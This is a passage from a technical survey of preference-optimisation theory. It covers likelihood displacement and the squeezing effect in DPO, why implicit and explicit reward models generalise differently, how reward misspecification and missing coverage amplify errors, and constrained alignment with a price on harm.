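Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering makes the dataset twenty times smaller, which might itself limit the damage, so the experiment with sets of 512 comparisons is better evidence for the score because it held the amount of data fixed.

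Filtered training used the same networks and ended with more refusals, so those networks could represent a safer policy than the one unfiltered DPO produced. The lower refusal rate under unfiltered DPO therefore came from the training path.

Later papers confirm the effect but disagree about the remedy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the fact that the implicit reward is not normalised across responses outside the data, and adds a regulariser to compensate. The three-response example fits this explanation, since DPO's loss there does not depend on the probability of "Yes".

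*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, and its method, MixDPO, keeps them and uses a training curriculum. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than DPOP and than DPO with a supervised term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as local comparison signals instead of putting them directly into a DPO-style loss. If these results hold up, these pairs contain useful information and the problem is how DPO uses them.

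### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the first-order formula into three factors. For a step on prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$, the log-probabilities of all outputs on another prompt $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal A(x_o)\;\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal G(x_u,y_u).$$

$\mathcal G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, and gives the direction and strength of the update. $\mathcal K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits on the two prompts, and determines how much the update on one prompt changes the logits on the other. $\mathcal A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, accounting for the fact that probabilities sum to one. For example, training a handwritten-digit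 classifier on a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. To extend the formula from one step to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable.

Supervised training only pushes responses up, but DPO also pushes rejected ones down. Suppose each response has its own logit and a step only lowers the log-probability of a rejected response $y_l$. A step of size $c$ lowers that response's logit by $c\,(1-\pi(y_l))$ and raises every other logit by $c$ times that response's own probability. With $c = 1$ and four responses:

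| | Most likely | Second | Third | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Change in logit | +0.90 | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

The rejected response had a probability of only 0.01, but the most likely response gained almost 0.06, mostly from two responses that nobody rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that the rejected response loses probability and the most likely of the others gains it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected response is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a small softmax regression with no language model. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same dynamic in reinforcement learning, where penalizing errors can shift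 a policy's probability toward its dominant answers and away from other valid ones.

Squeezing can happen without shared parameters, but it can't explain the experiments with "No" and "Never". When both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the upward push on one and the downward push on the other cancel out in the remaining logits, except for effects due to similarity between the tokens' vectors. After two longer responses diverge, the downward push acts in contexts that don't occur in the preferred response. If every context had its own logits, squeezing in those contexts wouldn't affect the preferred response. It does so only because the contexts share parameters.

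Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 comparisons. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected one and the other responses they tracked all became less likely. But the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen in supervised training, from −130 to −90. A policy that puts this much probability on its most likely tokens may start to repeat itself.

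Not all the influence on other responses was harmful. Rephrasings of preferred responses lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, although neither appeared in the training data. The model had therefore generalised the relative preference, even though both kinds of rephrasing became less likely.

Their remedy is to give the model supervised training on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. The table shows how often two judges preferred the resulting model to one with ordinary supervised training, after both had the same number of DPO epochs.

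| DPO epochs | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training makes the model slightly worse before DPO but better afterwards. The models with and without it have the same architecture, so the difference comes from where DPO starts. This explanation also supports training on the model's own responses, as on-policy methods do, because the model then rarely gives a rejected response a very low probability.

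### Two reward models that differ in the last layer

Parameter sharing also affects how well a reward model ranks responses it has never seen. An explicit reward model computes the score $\langle\mathbf u, \mathbf h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $\mathbf h_{x,y}$ is the network's hidden vector for the whole prompt and response and $\mathbf u$ is a trained vector. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones.

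Razin and colleagues (2025) first tested whether the generation-verification gap is the cause. They proved that an implicit reward model can learn to rank responses without learning to generate good ones. It can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference policy almost never produces a correct answer, the trained policy may still almost never produce one.

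They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit model, built on Pythia 1B, ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but generated no correct cycles. This is evidence against the idea that implicit models rank poorly because they also have to generate. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' argument that easier checking helps RLHF find a better policy, since ranking and generating are different measures.

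Their own explanation, that implicit rewards rely too much on particular tokens, comes from the first-order formula. Freeze the hidden vectors and train only the last layer. A step on one pair then changes the explicit reward of a new response by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle \mathbf h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; \mathbf h_{x,y_w} - \mathbf h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

Training raises a new response's reward if its hidden vector is more aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's, whatever words it uses. For the implicit reward, however, each inner product of hidden vectors is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but may be negative when they differ, so a paraphrase of a preferred response can lose reward.

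In the simplest case, every response is a single token. The implicit model has a separate output vector for each token, and training on a pair changes only the vectors of its two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training therefore keep their original reward difference of zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%, even though it fits the training set perfectly. The explicit model also fits the training set and can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden vectors represent meaning well.

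This failure occurs because tokens share too few parameters. With hidden vectors of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the explicit model trains 4,000 parameters in its last layer, while the implicit model trains 200 million. The extra parameters don't help the implicit model with unseen tokens, because updating one token's output vector doesn't change the others.

Razin and colleagues then trained whole networks. In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer paraphrases of the rejected responses.

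The results on ordinary datasets are more mixed. The table gives average accuracy over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
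| | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on chat, though, implicit models were 10 percentage points better on mathematics and code, and the token-level explanation doesn't predict so large an advantage. The implicit reward also differs in using a reference policy and hidden vectors from unfinished responses, but neither difference accounted for the gap.

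*RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark of diverse preferences, also found that explicit reward models ranked responses better than DPO policies built on the same network. But one of the best explicit models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, still ranked only about 70% of the benchmark's pairs correctly.

### How closely are outputs on different prompts tied?

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured how much a language model's outputs on different texts depend on one another. They built a matrix with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The rank is the number of rows needed to reproduce all the others as weighted sums, so a low rank means that outputs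 on many prompts can be calculated from outputs on a few.

The experiment used about 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. The singular values, which measure how much each independent component contributes, fell approximately as $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is a component's position counting from the largest. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.536 for OLMo 7B and about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo 1B.

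If the exponent is above one half, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but below one half, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above one half, so their outputs are tied together in this sense. But with an exponent of 0.536, the relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation to a very large matrix would shrink only roughly as $r^{-0.036}$, and halving it would take about 200 million times the rank. The untrained network's exponent suggests that the ties come mostly from learning language, since the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

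The gradients, rather than the rank of the outputs, determine how one update spreads. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that if the final hidden vector has $D$ entries, one gradient step can change the matrix of next-token logits by a matrix of rank at most $2D$. With $D = 4{,}000$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 8,000, while the change that would reduce the loss fastest can have a rank of up to 50,000. A single step therefore has to move many outputs together, although a long run of steps can combine many of these changes.

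### When does sharing help?

Let $m_i$ be the log-probability of the preferred response in pair $i$ minus that of the rejected one. A DPO step on pair $i$ changes $m_j$ by about $\eta\beta g_i\langle\nabla m_i,\nabla m_j\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ is the DPO scaling parameter, and $g_i > 0$ is the sigmoid weight on pair $i$ in the gradient. If the inner product is positive, training on pair $i$ also increases $m_j$, so the model can learn to rank pair $j$ correctly without ever training on it. If it is negative, a step on either pair reverses some of the progress on the other.

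When two gradients have a negative inner product but are linearly independent, some small change in the parameters still widens both gaps, and training on both pairs can find it. In the policy with two prompts and one parameter, however, the gradients for answering the harmless question and for refusing the dangerous request point in exactly opposite directions. No order of training or choice of optimiser can improve both, because the policy class is too small.

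The effects of training carry over most reliably when new prompts call for responses seen in training. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) gives conditions under which DPO predicts preferences correctly on new prompts after a finite number of gradient steps. Razin and colleagues point out that this result covers cases where the same responses appear in training and testing. Their own result for unseen tokens shows how much the guarantee depends on that overlap.

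Refusals are a practical case of familiar responses to new prompts, since one short refusal suits many dangerous requests. Developers want a model trained to refuse those requests to refuse rewordings of them too, but not harmless questions that resemble them, such as how to kill a computer process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, uses Ren and Sutherland's formula to calculate how training on one prompt affects the response to another. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only the first token of the response.

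## How much can a small approximation error cost?

A reward model that is off by only 0.05 on average can lead to a policy that loses several points of true reward, because optimisation favours responses with high learned rewards, including those the model overrates. But if the error is at most $\epsilon$ on every possible response, the loss is at most $2\epsilon$. Guarantees therefore depend heavily on whether the error is measured as an average or a maximum. They also depend on whether training finds the most accurate reward model in the class.

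### The linear case without approximation error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start from a true reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y) = \langle\theta^*, \varphi(x,y)\rangle$. The true reward is realizable, and a maximum-likelihood fit to $n$ comparisons gives weights $\hat\theta$ that satisfy, with high probability,

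$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the data, where $z$ is the difference between the feature vectors of two compared responses. The constant $C$ depends on the confidence level and grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The squared left-hand side is the average squared error in reward gaps over the compared pairs. It shrinks with more data, but it is a weak measure of the error in directions where the data contain few comparisons.

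An example with four responses shows how much those directions can matter.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,1,0)$ | −0.9 |
| B | $(1,0,0)$ | −1.0 |
| C | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 |
| D | $(0,1,0)$ | 0.1 |

One comparison is between B and C, and all the others are between A and B. With probability 0.27, an annotator prefers B to C. The fit then gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that picks the highest learned reward chooses A or B instead of D, for a loss of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons of A with B the developer adds.

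Their remedy is pessimism, which ranks each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The comparisons of A with B measure the second feature accurately, and C and D differ only in that feature, so the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They see the KL penalty in RLHF as a practical form of pessimism.

For nonlinear rewards, the bound has a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows and that depends on the reward's curvature with respect to its parameters. This term is a limitation of the proof, not an approximation error, because the true parameters still minimise the loss when data are unlimited.

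### Which terms remain with unlimited data?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, extend the analysis to rewards that no linear function matches. They consider linear reward models with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss is the gap in expected true reward between the trained policy and the best policy without a KL penalty. Their upper bounds have three terms, given here up to constants and logarithms:

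| Source of loss | RLHF | DPO | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | The same | None, but a smaller $\beta$ reduces it |
| Estimation | $\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $\Lambda_P\,d_P/(\beta n)$ | Vanishes |
| Approximation | $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ | The smaller of $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ and $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$ | None at fixed $\beta$ |

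$\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the best policy without a penalty, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the log-linear policy closest to $\pi^*$. The factors $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ are large when the comparisons vary little in some direction. The approximation error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is the closest linear reward's largest error over all prompts and responses.

By the identity used to derive DPO, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$ is exactly the amount by which $\pi_{\theta^*}$ falls short of the best policy, $\pi^*$, on the penalised objective. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can avoid this approximation error. If $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so does the error, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded. But it may not stay bounded, because $\pi^*$ becomes more concentrated on the best response as $\beta$ falls, and a restricted policy may be unable to stay close to it.

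Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the limit on the weights stops any policy from giving the bad response a probability below 10%. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the KL divergence from 0.67 to 9.7, and $\beta$ times the divergence rises from 0.067 to 0.097. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this product approaches 0.1, the least reward that any allowed policy can lose. Nika and colleagues also limit the weights of their log-linear policies, so the KL divergence generally does not stay bounded as $\beta$ falls.

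The proof also multiplies the KL term by $Y e^{2B}$, where $Y$ is the number of possible responses and $B$ is the limit on the weights. There are $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the smaller of DPO's two approximation terms is in practice $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, the same as for RLHF.

### An error that is small everywhere can still grow

Even $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ can be too small. The estimation step in both proofs reuses the rate from the realizable case, as if the labels came from the closest linear reward. But the labels come from the true reward, so the fit converges to the projection onto the class, which may be a different linear reward.

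Suppose a reward model is linear in the number of citations in an answer. The data compare only answers with no citations and answers with one.

| Citations | True reward | Closest linear reward | Linear reward fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.515 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.415 | 0.70 |

Some linear reward is within 0.015 of the true reward for all three answers. But adding one citation improves the answer by 0.02, so unlimited comparisons between zero and one citation produce a slope of 0.02 per citation. The fitted reward then overrates the ten-citation answer by 0.30. With a weak enough KL penalty, the policy writes ten citations and loses 0.12 in true reward, which is four times $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. If the data compared all three pairs equally often, the fitted slope would be slightly negative and the loss would fall to 0.02.

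A better choice of comparisons therefore limits the damage, but even the best choice may not remove it. Bandit theory, which studies learners that try actions and observe noisy rewards, has worked out by how much. Let the true reward be within $\epsilon$ of some linear function of $d$ features for every response, and let $G$ be the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the responses that the learner tries. The misfit can then shift the least-squares prediction for a response with features $\varphi$ by at most

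$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\varphi^\top G^{-1}\varphi}.$$

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2020) uses a classical theorem on experimental design by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. The theorem shows that the learner can always choose responses for which the square root is at most $\sqrt d$. The learner can therefore find a response within about $\epsilon\sqrt d$ of the best after trying relatively few. With 4,096 features, roughly the size of the final hidden vector in an 8-billion-parameter model, the factor $\sqrt d$ is 64. An error of 0.01 everywhere then allows a loss of order 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

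*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the construction behind the matching lower bound. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for a million nearly perpendicular unit vectors. In an example with a million responses, each response gets one of these vectors, and one response has a reward of $6\epsilon$ while the others have 0. A linear reward that points along the good response's vector is exactly right for that response and within $\epsilon$ of zero for the rest, so the linear class fits every reward to within $\epsilon$. But trying a response with reward 0 reveals nothing about which of the remaining ones is good, so a learner has to try most of the million to find it.

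The amplification disappears under some conditions:

- **The error is small compared with the reward gaps.** Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, show that if $\epsilon$ is below roughly $\Delta/\sqrt d$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best response and any other, the learner does about as well as with a realizable reward.
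- **The error is small for good responses.** Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, allow each response an error proportional to how much worse it is than the best one. A standard algorithm designed for realizable rewards then still converges to the best response.

Preference data are unlikely to satisfy the condition on gaps, because many prompts have several almost equally good answers. The condition on good responses is more plausible, since it allows large errors in a reward model's scores for nonsense as long as nonsense still ranks low. The citation example violates this condition, because the model ranks the worst of the three answers first. The $\sqrt d$ bound is also a worst case, reached only when the misfits line up in the most damaging direction. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel in the fit.

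### An error that is small only on average

Developers measure the average error on held-out data, but they cannot measure the largest error over all responses. Errors on a rare type of response barely affect the average.

Extend the citation example to answers padded with 150 citations, most of them invented. The linear model scores them 3 points above ordinary answers, but their true reward is 2 points below. The reference policy writes one with probability $p = 0.0001$. For simplicity, suppose that all ordinary answers have a reward of 0 and the model scores them correctly. The average squared error is $0.0001 \times 5^2 = 0.0025$, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. RLHF multiplies the odds of a padded answer by $e^{3/\beta}$:

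| $\beta$ | P(padded) after RLHF | Density ratio | KL divergence | Loss in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 388 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 6,878 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The density ratio is the probability of a padded answer under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The average squared error on the trained policy's own responses is the original average squared error multiplied by this ratio. At $\beta = 0.3$ the ratio is 6,878, so the average squared error rises from 0.0025 to $0.0025\times 6{,}878 \approx 17$, and the typical error rises from 0.05 to about 4.1.

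Halving $p$ halves the measured error, but the KL penalty for moving to the rare type is only about $\log(1/p)$. The policy produces padded answers at least half the time once the learned advantage exceeds $\beta\log(1/p)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 3 is enough for any type with a probability above about $10^{-13}$. To rule out an error of this kind, developers would have to measure an average squared error of order $10^{-12}$, which is impossible with any held-out set.

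In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error in a learned reward model guarantees low regret (the shortfall in true reward relative to the best policy). But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which some reward model reaches that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch and show that similar problems persist under regularisation, including the KL penalty used in RLHF.

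The KL penalty prevents some failures. The trained policy never produces a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability, and with a large enough $\beta$ the loss is small, as in the first row of the table. But the density ratio can be large even when the KL divergence is small. At $\beta = 0.5$, the divergence is only 0.19, yet padded answers are 388 times as common as under the reference policy. A large $\beta$ also limits how much the policy can gain from the correct parts of the reward, so developers have a reason to lower it.

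These results are about the worst reward model with a given average error. In practice, a reward model might underrate a rare type of response as easily as overrate it, and underrating does little harm because the policy avoids those responses. But a language model can produce a vast number of rare types, and optimisation can go wrong if the reward model overrates just one of them.

### Coverage

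Coverage conditions limit the density ratio. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two of them. Under global coverage, no policy at all has a density ratio above $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for any response. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. If the average squared error of the learned reward under the reference policy is $\varepsilon$, the loss on the penalised objective is, up to constants,

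$$\text{DPO: } C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

$C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. The proofs apply whether $\varepsilon$ comes from limited data or from limited capacity.

DPO needs the stronger condition because its loss includes only the responses in the data and so doesn't control the probability of any others. Song and colleagues prove this with a reference policy that covers two of three responses. If the implicit rewards of those two are both $\sqrt\varepsilon$ below their correct values, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the DPO loss, but their probabilities no longer sum to one. The remainder, $1-e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$, goes to the third response. With $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy puts 9.5% of its probability on a response that the reference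 policy never gives. This makes its KL divergence from the reference policy infinite, and therefore also its loss in the KL-regularized objective.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the third response had a reference probability of one in a billion, it would add about 1.7 to the divergence. Whether this does any harm depends on how bad the response is, and the comparisons contain no information about that.

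RLHF avoids this failure for two reasons. It estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own responses, and its reward model gives every response a definite score. If all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues point out that RLHF with an unbounded reward model could fail in the same way as DPO, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Part of RLHF's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from assuming that only its reward is bounded. Limiting a DPO policy's logits would bound its implicit reward too, so in this case a smaller policy class would strengthen the guarantee.

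Neither guarantee gives a useful number for text. At least one 100-token response has a reference probability of at most $10^{-470}$, so if the policies include one that always gives that response, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$. For RLHF with $R' = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence is at most 60, which still allows very large density ratios. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still amplify errors exponentially, and assume that $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small. The bounds show that RLHF needs a weaker condition than DPO, but they don't show that either method is safe in practice.

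### When extrapolation replaces coverage

A policy class with shared parameters can compensate for responses missing from the data. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the data contain comparisons of only the first two. The true reward is linear with weights $(1,10)$, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as $(10,1)$, which would make the third response the worst and contradict its conclusion.) The observed gap of 4.5 between the first two rewards determines the other gaps, because the reward is linear and the features are evenly spaced along a line. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, both RLHF and DPO give the unseen third response a probability of 99%. Both responses in the data become less likely, which is a benign case of likelihood displacement.

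This works only because the true reward is linear. If the third response had a reward of 0, the comparisons of the first two would be the same, and both methods would put 99% of the probability on the worst response. The approximation error would not appear in the training loss, since a linear reward fits the observed pair perfectly.

Song and colleagues confirmed the favourable case in simulation. They used 100 responses with 16 features each and compared only the first 50. Both methods made the best response more likely, even though it was not among those 50. They then used a tabular class of 500 responses and compared only half of them. DPO made the uncompared half more likely on average, whatever their rewards.

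### What online data add

The same paper proposes HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from unlabelled responses generated by the current policy. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
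| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy, as the theory predicts. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$, tuned to match HyPO's divergence, would show whether the higher win rate comes from the online samples or only from staying closer to the reference policy. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's learned reward function may also generalise better.

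New labels on the policy's own responses can show that padded answers are bad. Unlabelled samples can restrain the policy but cannot show this. At $\beta = 0.3$, more than two thirds of the answers in the citation example would be padded, and a few dozen comparisons with ordinary answers would show that annotators dislike them. The refitted linear model would still be wrong for some citation counts, but it would no longer rank padded answers above ordinary ones. New labels reduce the harm from approximation error by moving the remaining error to responses that the policy rarely gives.

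### Does RLHF lose less than DPO as misspecification grows?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, compares the expected reward of DPO and RLHF as a misspecification parameter $\gamma$ increases. Over 50 trials with $n = 500$, RLHF's advantage grew with $\gamma$ when another parameter, $W$, was at least 1,024. At $W = 256$, both methods degraded by similar amounts. If $W$ is the width of the reward model, RLHF's advantage depended on a wide reward model.

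Theory gives a reason to expect this. If the policy class is unrestricted and the error $e$ in the learned reward is small compared with $\beta$, the loss on the penalised objective is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\,e(x,y)\big].$$

A small approximation error causes a second-order loss, so halving the error divides the loss by four. The same formula applies to RLHF's reward model and DPO's implicit reward. With a restricted policy class, the penalized objective is also flat near its maximum if it is smooth there, so a small shift in the policy away from the maximum again causes only a second-order loss. Expected reward without the penalty is not flat there, so it can change in proportion to the shift.

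A theorem that gave DPO a first-order loss and RLHF a second-order one would therefore need an additional assumption. It could measure the two methods by different objectives, or assume that the reward model removes most of the misspecification, so that its error is of order $\gamma^2$ while DPO's is of order $\gamma$. Such an assumption would largely presuppose the conclusion. RLHF's advantage over DPO in Shi and colleagues' comparison also depended on a reward model that could express more than the policy.

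Guo's analysis also concerns misspecified preference models, so some of the loss may come from a wrong assumption about how annotators choose. A larger reward model would not fix that assumption.

### What a full theory would need

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* proves its main guarantees for policy classes that contain the best policy, and it states that they do not cover misspecification. It says a more general guarantee should express the error as the sum of an estimation term and an approximation term. The estimation term measures the distance between the trained policy and the one that training would reach with unlimited data, and the approximation term measures the distance between that unlimited-data policy and the best policy.

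The policy that best fits the preferences may be far from the best policy, so the approximation term may be much larger than the distance from the best policy to the nearest member of the class. Each of the three methods the paper develops would also converge to its own best approximation, so different methods may have different limits.

According to the paper, a full theory would require three additions:

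- a proof that each method has a single limit, or control over the whole set of possible limits
- a calibration condition, under which the training objective gets worse roughly in proportion to a policy's distance from the best one
- inequalities that add the resulting approximation term to the known statistical rates

The calibration condition is the hardest to justify for preference data. In the citation example it fails because the data contain no answers with ten citations, so the training objective cannot penalise a wrong score for them. Checking the condition for a language model would require knowing how good its responses are, even for kinds of responses that annotators have rarely compared.

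## Do safety guarantees hold when the set of policies is restricted?

Safety guarantees do not hold in general when the set of policies is restricted. Constrained alignment trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a limit. Its guarantees depend on a theorem about the set of all policies. In a restricted set, the best safe policy may be much less helpful, and the usual training method may fail to find it. Restriction can also help by removing policies that would score well under a flawed reward.

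### A price on harm

Let $c(x,y)$ be the harm of a response, as scored by a cost model that developers train on human judgements, much as they train a reward model for helpfulness. Constrained alignment solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

The standard approach replaces the limit with a price $\lambda\ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

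$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb E[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb E[c]-\tau\big).$$

Maximising $L$ for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ is ordinary RLHF with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The maximum, $D(\lambda)$, is never below $P^*$, the best value of the constrained problem, because $L$ applies no net penalty to a policy within the limit. If the lowest $D(\lambda)$ equals $P^*$, strong duality holds, and a developer only has to find the right $\lambda$.

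When all policies are allowed, strong duality holds whenever some policy's expected harm is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). This is because averaging the probabilities of two policies gives a third policy, whose expected reward and harm are the averages of theirs and whose KL penalty is no larger than the average. A graph of the best value against the harm limit is therefore concave, so every point on it touches a straight line that never goes below the graph. The slope of that line is $\lambda$, the penalty weight on harm. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved the same result for tasks with many steps by applying this argument to how often a policy visits each state and action.

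The argument fails for a neural network of fixed size. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their probabilities, and usually no single network of that size can reproduce the mixture of their policies. The graph can then have dents, and no penalty weight makes the policies inside a dent optimal.

### Methods that rely on the unrestricted optimum

*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced the approach for language models. It alternates between updating the model to raise $L$ and updating the multiplier based on the model's recent average cost.

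Later methods used the closed-form optimum from DPO's derivation, which holds over all policies, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

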